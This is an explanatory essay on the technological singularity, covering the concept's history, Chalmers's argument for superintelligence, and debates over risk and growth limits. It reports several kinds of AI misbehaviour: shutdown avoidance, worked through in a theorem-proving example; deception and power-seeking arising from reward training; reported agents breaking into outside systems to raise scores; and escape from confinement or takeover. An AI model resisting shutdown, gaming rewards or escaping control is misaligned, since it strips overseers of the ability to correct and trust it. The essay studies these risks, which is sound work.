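# The technological singularity and human survival

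## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which an artificial general intelligence keeps improving its own cognitive performance and becomes a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one. Many people think that making this transition go well is one of humanity's most important tasks, alongside preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Others don't expect a singularity, fear its delay more than its arrival, or think that survival is the wrong thing to worry about. People disagree partly because writers since the 1950s have used the word "singularity" for several different things.

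### From general intelligence to superintelligence

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is not an AGI. Of all this work, AI research matters most. It involves thinking of better ways to train models, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and an AGI could do all of that too.

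Recursive self-improvement then becomes possible, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. Humans may stay in the loop, choosing problems and checking results, or they may drop out. The generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved successor it helped build.

Only some programs that change themselves are on this path. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adopts a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program alters its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better at its task within a fixed method, and the gains shrink over time. Automated search for better neural network designs is an example. In strong self-improvement, the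 system also gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level. Their judgement concerns systems that modify themselves, but a laboratory also creates an improvement loop when its staff use one model to write the code for the next. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, the AI company Anthropic says that its model Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into its production systems.

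If the loop runs fast enough, it causes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that compresses years of progress into months or less. The loop alone does not guarantee one. Most fields of research show diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement takes more effort than the last. The loop slows down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them.

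The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on which parts of the technology have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* starts with a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms are enough to sustain the process while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. If better algorithms are not enough, AI may also have to design better chips, and if that falls short, it may have to speed up chip production too. The delays grow with each step, because a new round of software takes as long as training a new model, while a new round of chip production can require building factories.

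The end point of this development is a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Zhang and colleagues describe the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. But an explosion might not happen. An AGI might find AI research as slow and expensive as humans do. Or recursive self-improvement might work but take decades, in which case the world would reach the end state without an explosion. That slow case would still count as a technological singularity because the definition doesn't specify a speed.

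### How the word acquired its senses

The earliest known use of the term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science.

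The idea came from the statistician Irving John Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The philosopher David Chalmers later recast the idea as a formal argument.

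*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the central passage from Good, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good reasons that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

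Good's proviso that the machine be docile applies only to the last step, in which people can stop inventing and live off the results. He did not make the explosion itself conditional on it. The proviso is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Vinge thought Good had recognized the runaway improvement but passed over its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good's loop also begins with a machine already far above human level, whereas the definition of the technological singularity begins with an AGI, which is roughly at human level.

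Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the arrival of the kind of machine Good had described. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, and thought that without it the world would get a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads, while animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection can work. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

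Vinge described four ways the singularity could happen. A computer might "wake up", a large network and its users might wake up together, or people might become superhuman through close links with computers or through biology. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, and wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which thinks as a human does but much faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in kind. To illustrate the gap, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand dog years would ever arrive at a human insight.

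The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the subject from machines to people. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. Human thought would finish merging with technology, leaving no distinction between human and machine. Two decades later, *The Singularity is Nearer* described this merger more concretely, with people extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and kept to a date of around 2045. Both books attribute the change to what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the later book as when the earlier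 one appeared.

Kurzweil also reads exponential growth into Ulam's sentence, but Ulam described only accelerating progress, which need not be exponential. The merger matters more for human survival, because if humans and machines become one, there is no separate party for humans to lose control to. Kurzweil's optimism depends on that merger, so it loses its support if the machine remains separate from humans, as Good's does.

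In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity"; in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we are now in it, and Elon Musk said that it had arrived. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting, and he wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that its early stages were evident. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Clark has in mind a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up discovery, discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow better AI.

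Those are claims that a process has started, which doesn't mean it will reach its end state. Several researchers made that objection to Altman in replies that Shivam collected. Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because AI systems cannot yet learn continually.

### Three claims that the word runs together

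The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the existing uses of the term into three schools of thought. The first claims that technological change accelerates because each advance speeds up later ones. The second claims that the future becomes unpredictable once minds smarter than ours are shaping it. The third claims that machines or enhanced humans improve their own intelligence, which makes them better at improving it further. Modest versions of these claims support one another, but strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's exponential curves to 2099 is denying both that the world after superhuman AI is unpredictable and that progress will depart from those curves once faster minds take over the research.

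Games show how each claim can hold without the others. Kurzweil recalls that in 1992 the chess champion Garry Kasparov was scornful of computer chess. Computer power kept doubling every year, and five years later a computer, Deep Blue, beat him. Progress accelerated predictably, and humans designed every machine. If the engineers had then stopped improving Deep Blue, spectators still could not have predicted its next move, because that takes a player of Deep Blue's level, as Yudkowsky observes. Its play would have been unpredictable without any acceleration or self-improvement. A program that learns noughts and crosses by playing against itself does improve itself, but each round adds less than the last until its play is perfect, and anyone who knows the game can predict the outcome.

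Deep Blue also shows a weakness in the claim about unpredictability. A spectator who cannot guess its next move can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win. Similarly, someone who knows what a stronger mind is trying to achieve can know roughly where its efforts will lead without knowing what it will do. So arguments about the dangers of superintelligence can have some basis, which they would lack if its arrival made the future completely unpredictable.

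The idea of a technological singularity depends on the claim about self-improvement, not on smooth exponential curves or total unpredictability. Evidence against either of those is not by itself evidence against a singularity.

### Why nothing has to become infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. The kind relevant here occurs when a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. If capability after *t* years equals 1/(10 − *t*), it is 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and at ten years the formula requires dividing by zero. Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year is finite on every date.

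In theory, self-improvement can produce the explosive pattern. If the first AI system takes 52 weeks to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 52 + 26 + 13 + … = 104 weeks, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. If each generation is also better than its parent by the same factor, capability passes every limit before the two years are over.

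No physical process could do this, because training and experiments always take some time. If the model requires each generation to take at least a week, it no longer produces an infinity, and after about two years successors arrive once a week. Yet if each is 50 per cent more capable than the last, one year at that pace multiplies capability by more than a billion. A superintelligence requires only enough growth to take a machine far past human performance, and whether real research would allow even that depends on how steeply its returns diminish.

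Kurzweil also concedes that growth rates will stay finite. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change that people at their current level of intelligence cannot comprehend. The phrase attributed to von Neumann, "essential singularity", does not imply infinite growth either, because in complex analysis it means a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

### What could go wrong, and how badly

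Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or people in general, intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace powerful AI systems. Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. People might still be able to switch off and repair a system with the wrong goals, and a system beyond anyone's control might still happen to treat people well. The most serious fears are about a system with the wrong goals that nobody can stop.

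An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, in which people live on with no chance of recovery. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and pointed to the ways humans relate to animals. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending its future.

The ranking of dangers can depend on this difference. For example, a world of eight billion people might face two dangers. A war has a 5 per cent chance of killing two billion people, after which the survivors rebuild. A machine has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 100 million expected deaths for the war and 40 million for the machine, so a person who counts only those now alive should worry more about the war. But extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later. If the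 war's survivors eventually restore the population, the machine is the worse danger for anyone who counts more than twelve billion future people equally with the living. These numbers are invented, but others would produce the same reversal, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger to address first.

### The four views

People hold four competing views of the technological singularity. Some think human survival depends on the first superintelligence, and that its makers may get only one chance to build it well. Others expect AI to keep advancing without an intelligence explosion, slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. A third group thinks delay is the greater danger, because people would go on suffering and dying from problems that a superintelligence could solve. A fourth group argues that survival is the wrong focus. These groups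 disagree partly on technical questions, namely whether self-improvement can continue despite diminishing returns and whether humans would keep control of systems more capable than themselves. They also disagree about how the danger compares with nuclear war and engineered pathogens, how much survival should matter relative to other goods, and whether action now can change the outcome.

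## The view that human survival turns on the first superintelligence

People who hold this view claim that AI will surpass human intelligence and become superintelligent. They argue that a superintelligence would by default pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that its makers could not fix it afterwards. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these claims.

### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

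Chalmers turned Good's idea into a formal argument so that sceptics would have to name the premise they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" in his usage is at least as intelligent as an average human, so it corresponds roughly to an AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, which he places as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. In outline, he argues:

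1. Barring defeaters, human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. Barring defeaters, AI+ will follow human-level AI within decades.
3. Barring defeaters, AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.
4. Therefore, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because the conclusion would be trivial if "defeater" meant anything that could prevent a superintelligence. He also chose generous deadlines. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

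Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument about the brain. Every organ of the body, including the brain, seems to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. People should eventually be able to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and the result would be human-level AI. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might have no real mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on processes that no computer can carry out, but engineers might build machines that use those same processes. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical drives human behaviour and that nothing artificial could replace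 it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

He also argues that because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at reproduction does not give parents more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it run longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to defend now than it was in 2010.

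The third premise is a stricter form of Good's reasoning. Suppose that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can always design something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could design. Then enough repetitions lead from the first AI+ to superintelligence. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

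The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the series. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the series never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. Both lived in the same period, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when the easy discoveries run out. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the argument on this point.

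Someone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing can still accept a version of the argument. It requires some ability, plausibly programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. That ability must also be connected to others that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. Wisdom might not be connected to it, and then would not grow with the rest.

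Chalmers divides the defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are shortages of energy or other resources, and disasters such as a nuclear war that sets technology back. Motivational defeaters arise when someone could build the next system but doesn't. People might no longer want to build AI+, or governments might prevent it by law or by force. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, because people designed them that way or because successors would not serve their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Calling for a deliberate halt therefore doesn't refute his argument, which already allows for one.

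In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries, about seven of them wholly sceptical. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve only with extraordinary luck, and that any beings who wonder about it must live on a planet where that luck occurred. If so, human existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In response, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the argument from brain simulation to support the premise.

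Chalmers defended his position against the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers had stipulated a minimum gain at every step, so a critic has to explain why real systems would fall short of it. He added that speed could make up for a lack of cleverness, since a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human. Still, he admitted that he had no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible, and that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which none of the commentators had examined closely.

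He also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach others to be even better teachers, who would teach better ones still, so there should be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so it works only if designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

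The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, has since added evidence that AI progress has no natural stopping point at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, where programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the human birth canal limited the growth of the brain. These facts make it hard to believe that AI would stall for long at exactly the human level. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress beyond it, because a game of Go between programs can finish within minutes, and many experiments take far longer.

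### From superintelligence to danger

The argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous depends on a claim about its goals, since one whose goal was human flourishing would be no threat. The argument begins with what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a machine could understand human suffering perfectly and have no inclination to prevent it. Yudkowsky, in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), traced the idea to David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that writers leap from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be.

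Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers notes that if intelligence goes along with that kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" too. He leans towards Hume but is not certain. Even if Kant was right, his view offers limited reassurance, because the rationality he had in mind may already include morality, and a machine could be brilliant at designing chips or persuading officials without being rational in that sense.

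Orthogonality establishes only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. MIRI's researchers consider it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. *The problem* (2025), the version on the forum LessWrong, gives one reason: most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, and most states of the world it could bring about would not support human life. This reason is incomplete, because developers do not pick goals at random from all the possible ones.

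Holden Karnofsky's *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes how training can go wrong. Developers train AI by trial and error, rewarding the behaviour they like. But because developers are sometimes confused or mistaken, they sometimes penalise a system for telling them the truth and reward another for deceiving them. Over many rounds, such training can favour systems that aim at the reward itself, or at looking good, over systems that aim at what the developers wanted.

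The resulting goal could be deadly without being hostile. Chalmers imagined a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and concluded that humans could not expect to survive it in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share human values. Chalmers doubted that a far more powerful system would have much incentive to obey human laws, and thought that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

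The argument that a system merely indifferent to people would harm them rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a system the same reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) builds on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's observation that more resources help with nearly every goal, and argues that a superintelligence would have an incentive to take resources that people now use. Drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the agenda adds that the system would have incentives to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it. The Future of Life Institute (2015), in an article about the work of MIRI's Nate Soares, argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would probably disable its off switch because the switch could keep it from finishing its task.

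A machine need not fear death to resist being switched off. Suppose its only goal is to prove theorems, and it expects to prove 1,000 if it keeps running. There is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts, so it can expect 900 theorems if it leaves the switch alone and 1,000 if it disables the switch. If the operators are certain to switch it off when they catch it trying, an attempt raises the expected number of theorems only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. A machine with this goal would therefore leave the switch alone if it had even odds of success, but would try to disable it if it were almost certain to succeed.

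### Why there may be only one chance

Yudkowsky thinks the first superintelligence is very different from earlier inventions because its record while weak gives little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. While a system is weak, good behaviour is its best policy whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky returned to the theme in a May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The essay was soon a topic on a show recorded by Shapira, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026).

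Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change later designs to avoid it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction, and it might leave nobody alive to learn from the failure. Whether an alignment method is reliable enough to use therefore depends on whether people could survive its failure. Suppose a method works in 70 per cent of attempts. If people can survive a failure and try again, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is about 1 in 400. If they get only one attempt, the chance of failure is 30 per cent.

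Chalmers considered confining the system to a simulated world with no way out until people had checked it. He decided that a perfect seal is impossible or at least pointless, because a system that nobody observes is useless. Once people observe it, it can influence them, for example by offering to cure diseases or end poverty in return for access to the outside world. A superintelligence would understand human psychology well enough to know which offer would work. Chalmers still recommended confinement for the earlier stages, when researchers could study human-level AI and perhaps AI+ before deciding whether to go on.

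That recommendation exposes two assumptions in the one-chance argument. The first is that systems pass quickly from correctable to uncorrectable. If the change took decades, people would see many partial failures and could learn from them. The second is that nothing else of comparable power could restrain the first system that goes wrong. Chalmers himself observed that an AI+ determined to create something greater might face controls from other AI+ systems, provided it was not the first.

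### The case in late 2026

For decades, people made this argument when no machine existed to which it might apply. Its best-known recent advocate, Paul Christiano, works close to the development of such machines. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI on people's ratings that made modern chatbots possible. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

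Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave two reasons for alarm. The first is that full automation of AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. He thought AI might make more algorithmic progress within six months than in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second is that companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they had done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and described the figures as subjective.

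Christiano developed the case in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that nobody could stop them. In the text he published with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he sees a high risk of a takeover within three years. He thinks the odds would be roughly a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gives the coin flip as his estimate for the next few years but omits the condition about speed.

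Christiano's first lecture concerned the motives of AI systems. Training produces systems that pursue high scores. Some of them cheat to get those scores, and penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems to raise their scores, and Christiano asked what the same failure would look like in the systems of 2028. In his account, the agents did not yet treat humans as obstacles and did not aim for complete control. More capable agents might take over a company, spread across the internet, recruit human allies and expand from there.

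The second lecture dealt with the speed of AI progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a test built on freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40 per cent by November. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the whole previous decade had. Over two months, these developments raised his estimate of the probability of a sustained acceleration in AI from 50 per cent to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

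Much of Christiano's reasoning about the speed of AI progress depends on extending gains in mathematics to AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks machine learning resembles mathematics closely enough for similar gains, though he grants that it is messier and more limited by a shortage of computing power. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may require an experiment on thousands of chips.

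A few days after the lectures, Christiano gave a higher estimate on a podcast, summarised in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He said that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows down. His estimate for a single year had more than doubled since September. It is still one well-informed person's judgement, and he told his audience in Toronto that no quantitative model exists for calculating it.

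In September, a larger group including Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark had made a more cautious case in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. A company that automated this work could run many copies of its AI systems at once, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those researchers would help build better successors, and the group thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. People would have little or no oversight of research at that pace. The result could be superintelligent systems that permanently escape human control and marginalize humanity. The group also fears AI-enabled pandemics and a conflict between states over who reaches superintelligence first.

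Chan and colleagues reach Chalmers's third premise by a different argument. Chalmers needed each system to be a better designer than the last, but they rely largely on the number of copies, so the loop could start even if individual systems were no cleverer than the best human researchers. The loop would then depend more on chips, since every copy needs hardware to run on. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain and name limited computing power and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. They want governments to prepare anyway, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

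Some writers expect the starting condition to be met soon. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

### How certain the holders are

At one end of the range of opinion, MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Hinton's estimates have varied over time. MIRI quotes him as giving a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk of more than 50 per cent. In 2010, Chalmers gave no probability of disaster and asked only that people take the possibility seriously.

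These statements differ more in tone than in content because they concern different events. MIRI's claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with present methods, while Christiano's 10 per cent includes the chance that nobody builds one in the coming year. If a takeover required a superintelligence, his two November figures together would imply a takeover risk of about 30 per cent in a year when one arrived. His figures are also for takeover, which he thinks people might survive. He still calls that outcome terrible, since it would end human self-determination. A permanent takeover would count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

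A long chain of premises also magnifies small differences in confidence. Suppose the case has five steps. Someone who gives each step a probability of 95 per cent, assuming that the earlier steps hold, arrives at 77 per cent for the whole case. Someone who gives each step 80 per cent arrives at 33 per cent. Both consider every step likely, but only the first thinks disaster is more likely than not.

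Arithmetic explains only part of the gap between Christiano and MIRI's researchers. Christiano regards the current fixes for misbehaviour as promising but partial, and wants developers to slow down while they improve those fixes. MIRI's researchers do not expect anything close to present techniques to work on a superintelligence, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

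### From survival to priority

Many leading researchers have signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim that the first superintelligence will determine whether humanity survives is not enough to establish that conclusion. The eventual death of the sun will also determine the fate of anyone still on Earth, but people do not treat it as urgent.

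The argument for making extinction risk a priority also requires that the stakes be large, that the chance of extinction be more than negligible, and that action can reduce it. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and some would also count the later generations it would prevent. If a programme of research and regulation lowered the chance of extinction from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent, it would save four million lives on average, counting only people now alive. A programme that did not change the chance would save nobody, even if the chance were 95 per cent.

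Greater pessimism therefore does not automatically make the task more important. Someone who thought disaster unavoidable would have no reason to try to prevent it. The case for prioritizing the task depends as much on MIRI's claim that policy can still avert the catastrophe as on its four claims about the danger.

Chalmers defended a far more modest priority in his reply to critics. He argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. He conceded that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without doing a good deal of the thinking first. This argument is enough to justify a small field of research. Ranking the task among humanity's most important requires that further effort on AI prevent about as much harm as the same effort would against nuclear war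 or engineered pathogens. People who believe this often appeal to timing, arguing that if nobody can correct a superintelligence once it exists, all the useful work has to come before it.

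## The view that AI will advance without an explosion

People who hold this view expect AI to transform the world, but gradually enough for humans to stay in charge of it. Some doubt that AI could improve itself fast enough, for long enough, to cause an explosion. Others think the pace of research matters less than it seems, because even a highly capable AI system changes the world only as fast as people put it to use.

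### The growth that an explosion requires

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth assumption behind the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten) more intelligent than the average human.

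Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

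Thorstad answers that rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad considers sustained growth of this kind an extraordinary prediction, so he wants correspondingly strong evidence that it will happen, not just that it is physically possible.

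This is a good argument against an overnight leap, but a weaker one against slower growth. Machine intelligence could level off long after it has passed human intelligence. If it doubled every two years, a machine that started as intelligent as a human would be about a thousand times more intelligent after twenty years. That would still be a technological singularity, even though it would not be an explosion in Thorstad's sense.

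### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

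His opponents can accept all of this and reply that the number of researchers might grow faster than the difficulty. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier suggested, in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

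The chip figures fit this reply well. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research effort rose only eighteenfold. If the research workforce had grown nearly as fast as the transistor count, progress would have sped up. An AI workforce might grow that fast, because AI researchers run on the chips and algorithms they improve. The comparison is too favorable to the reply, though, because three million times as many transistors do not do three million times as much useful research. The returns to research on algorithms may also be quite different from those for chips.

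Thorstad's next reason for doubt is that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. If nine tenths of the work of building a better AI system became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations are likely candidates for the slow part.

But research that went ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year, which already counts as an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck prevents an explosion only if it affects a large share of the work. If half the work could not go any faster, for example, research could at most double in speed.

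Hendrik Luuk, a biologist at the drug company Pfizer, makes a newer version of the argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which simulates agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks promising hypotheses more often, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it. If one hypothesis in ten is good, an agent that knowingly picks a good one 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise guesses, succeeds in 91 per cent of its tests, compared with 19 per cent for an agent that knowingly picks a good one only 10 per cent of the time. The first agent is therefore less than five times as fast as the second, and its advantage never exceeds ninefold, however rare good hypotheses become. Slow tests held back even an agent that always picked a good hypothesis, which needed 9.4 units of time to finish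 when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

Luuk's model assumes much of this limit, because no agent in it can ever devise a quicker test. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is closer to purely digital work than drug development is, although training a large model still takes a long time.

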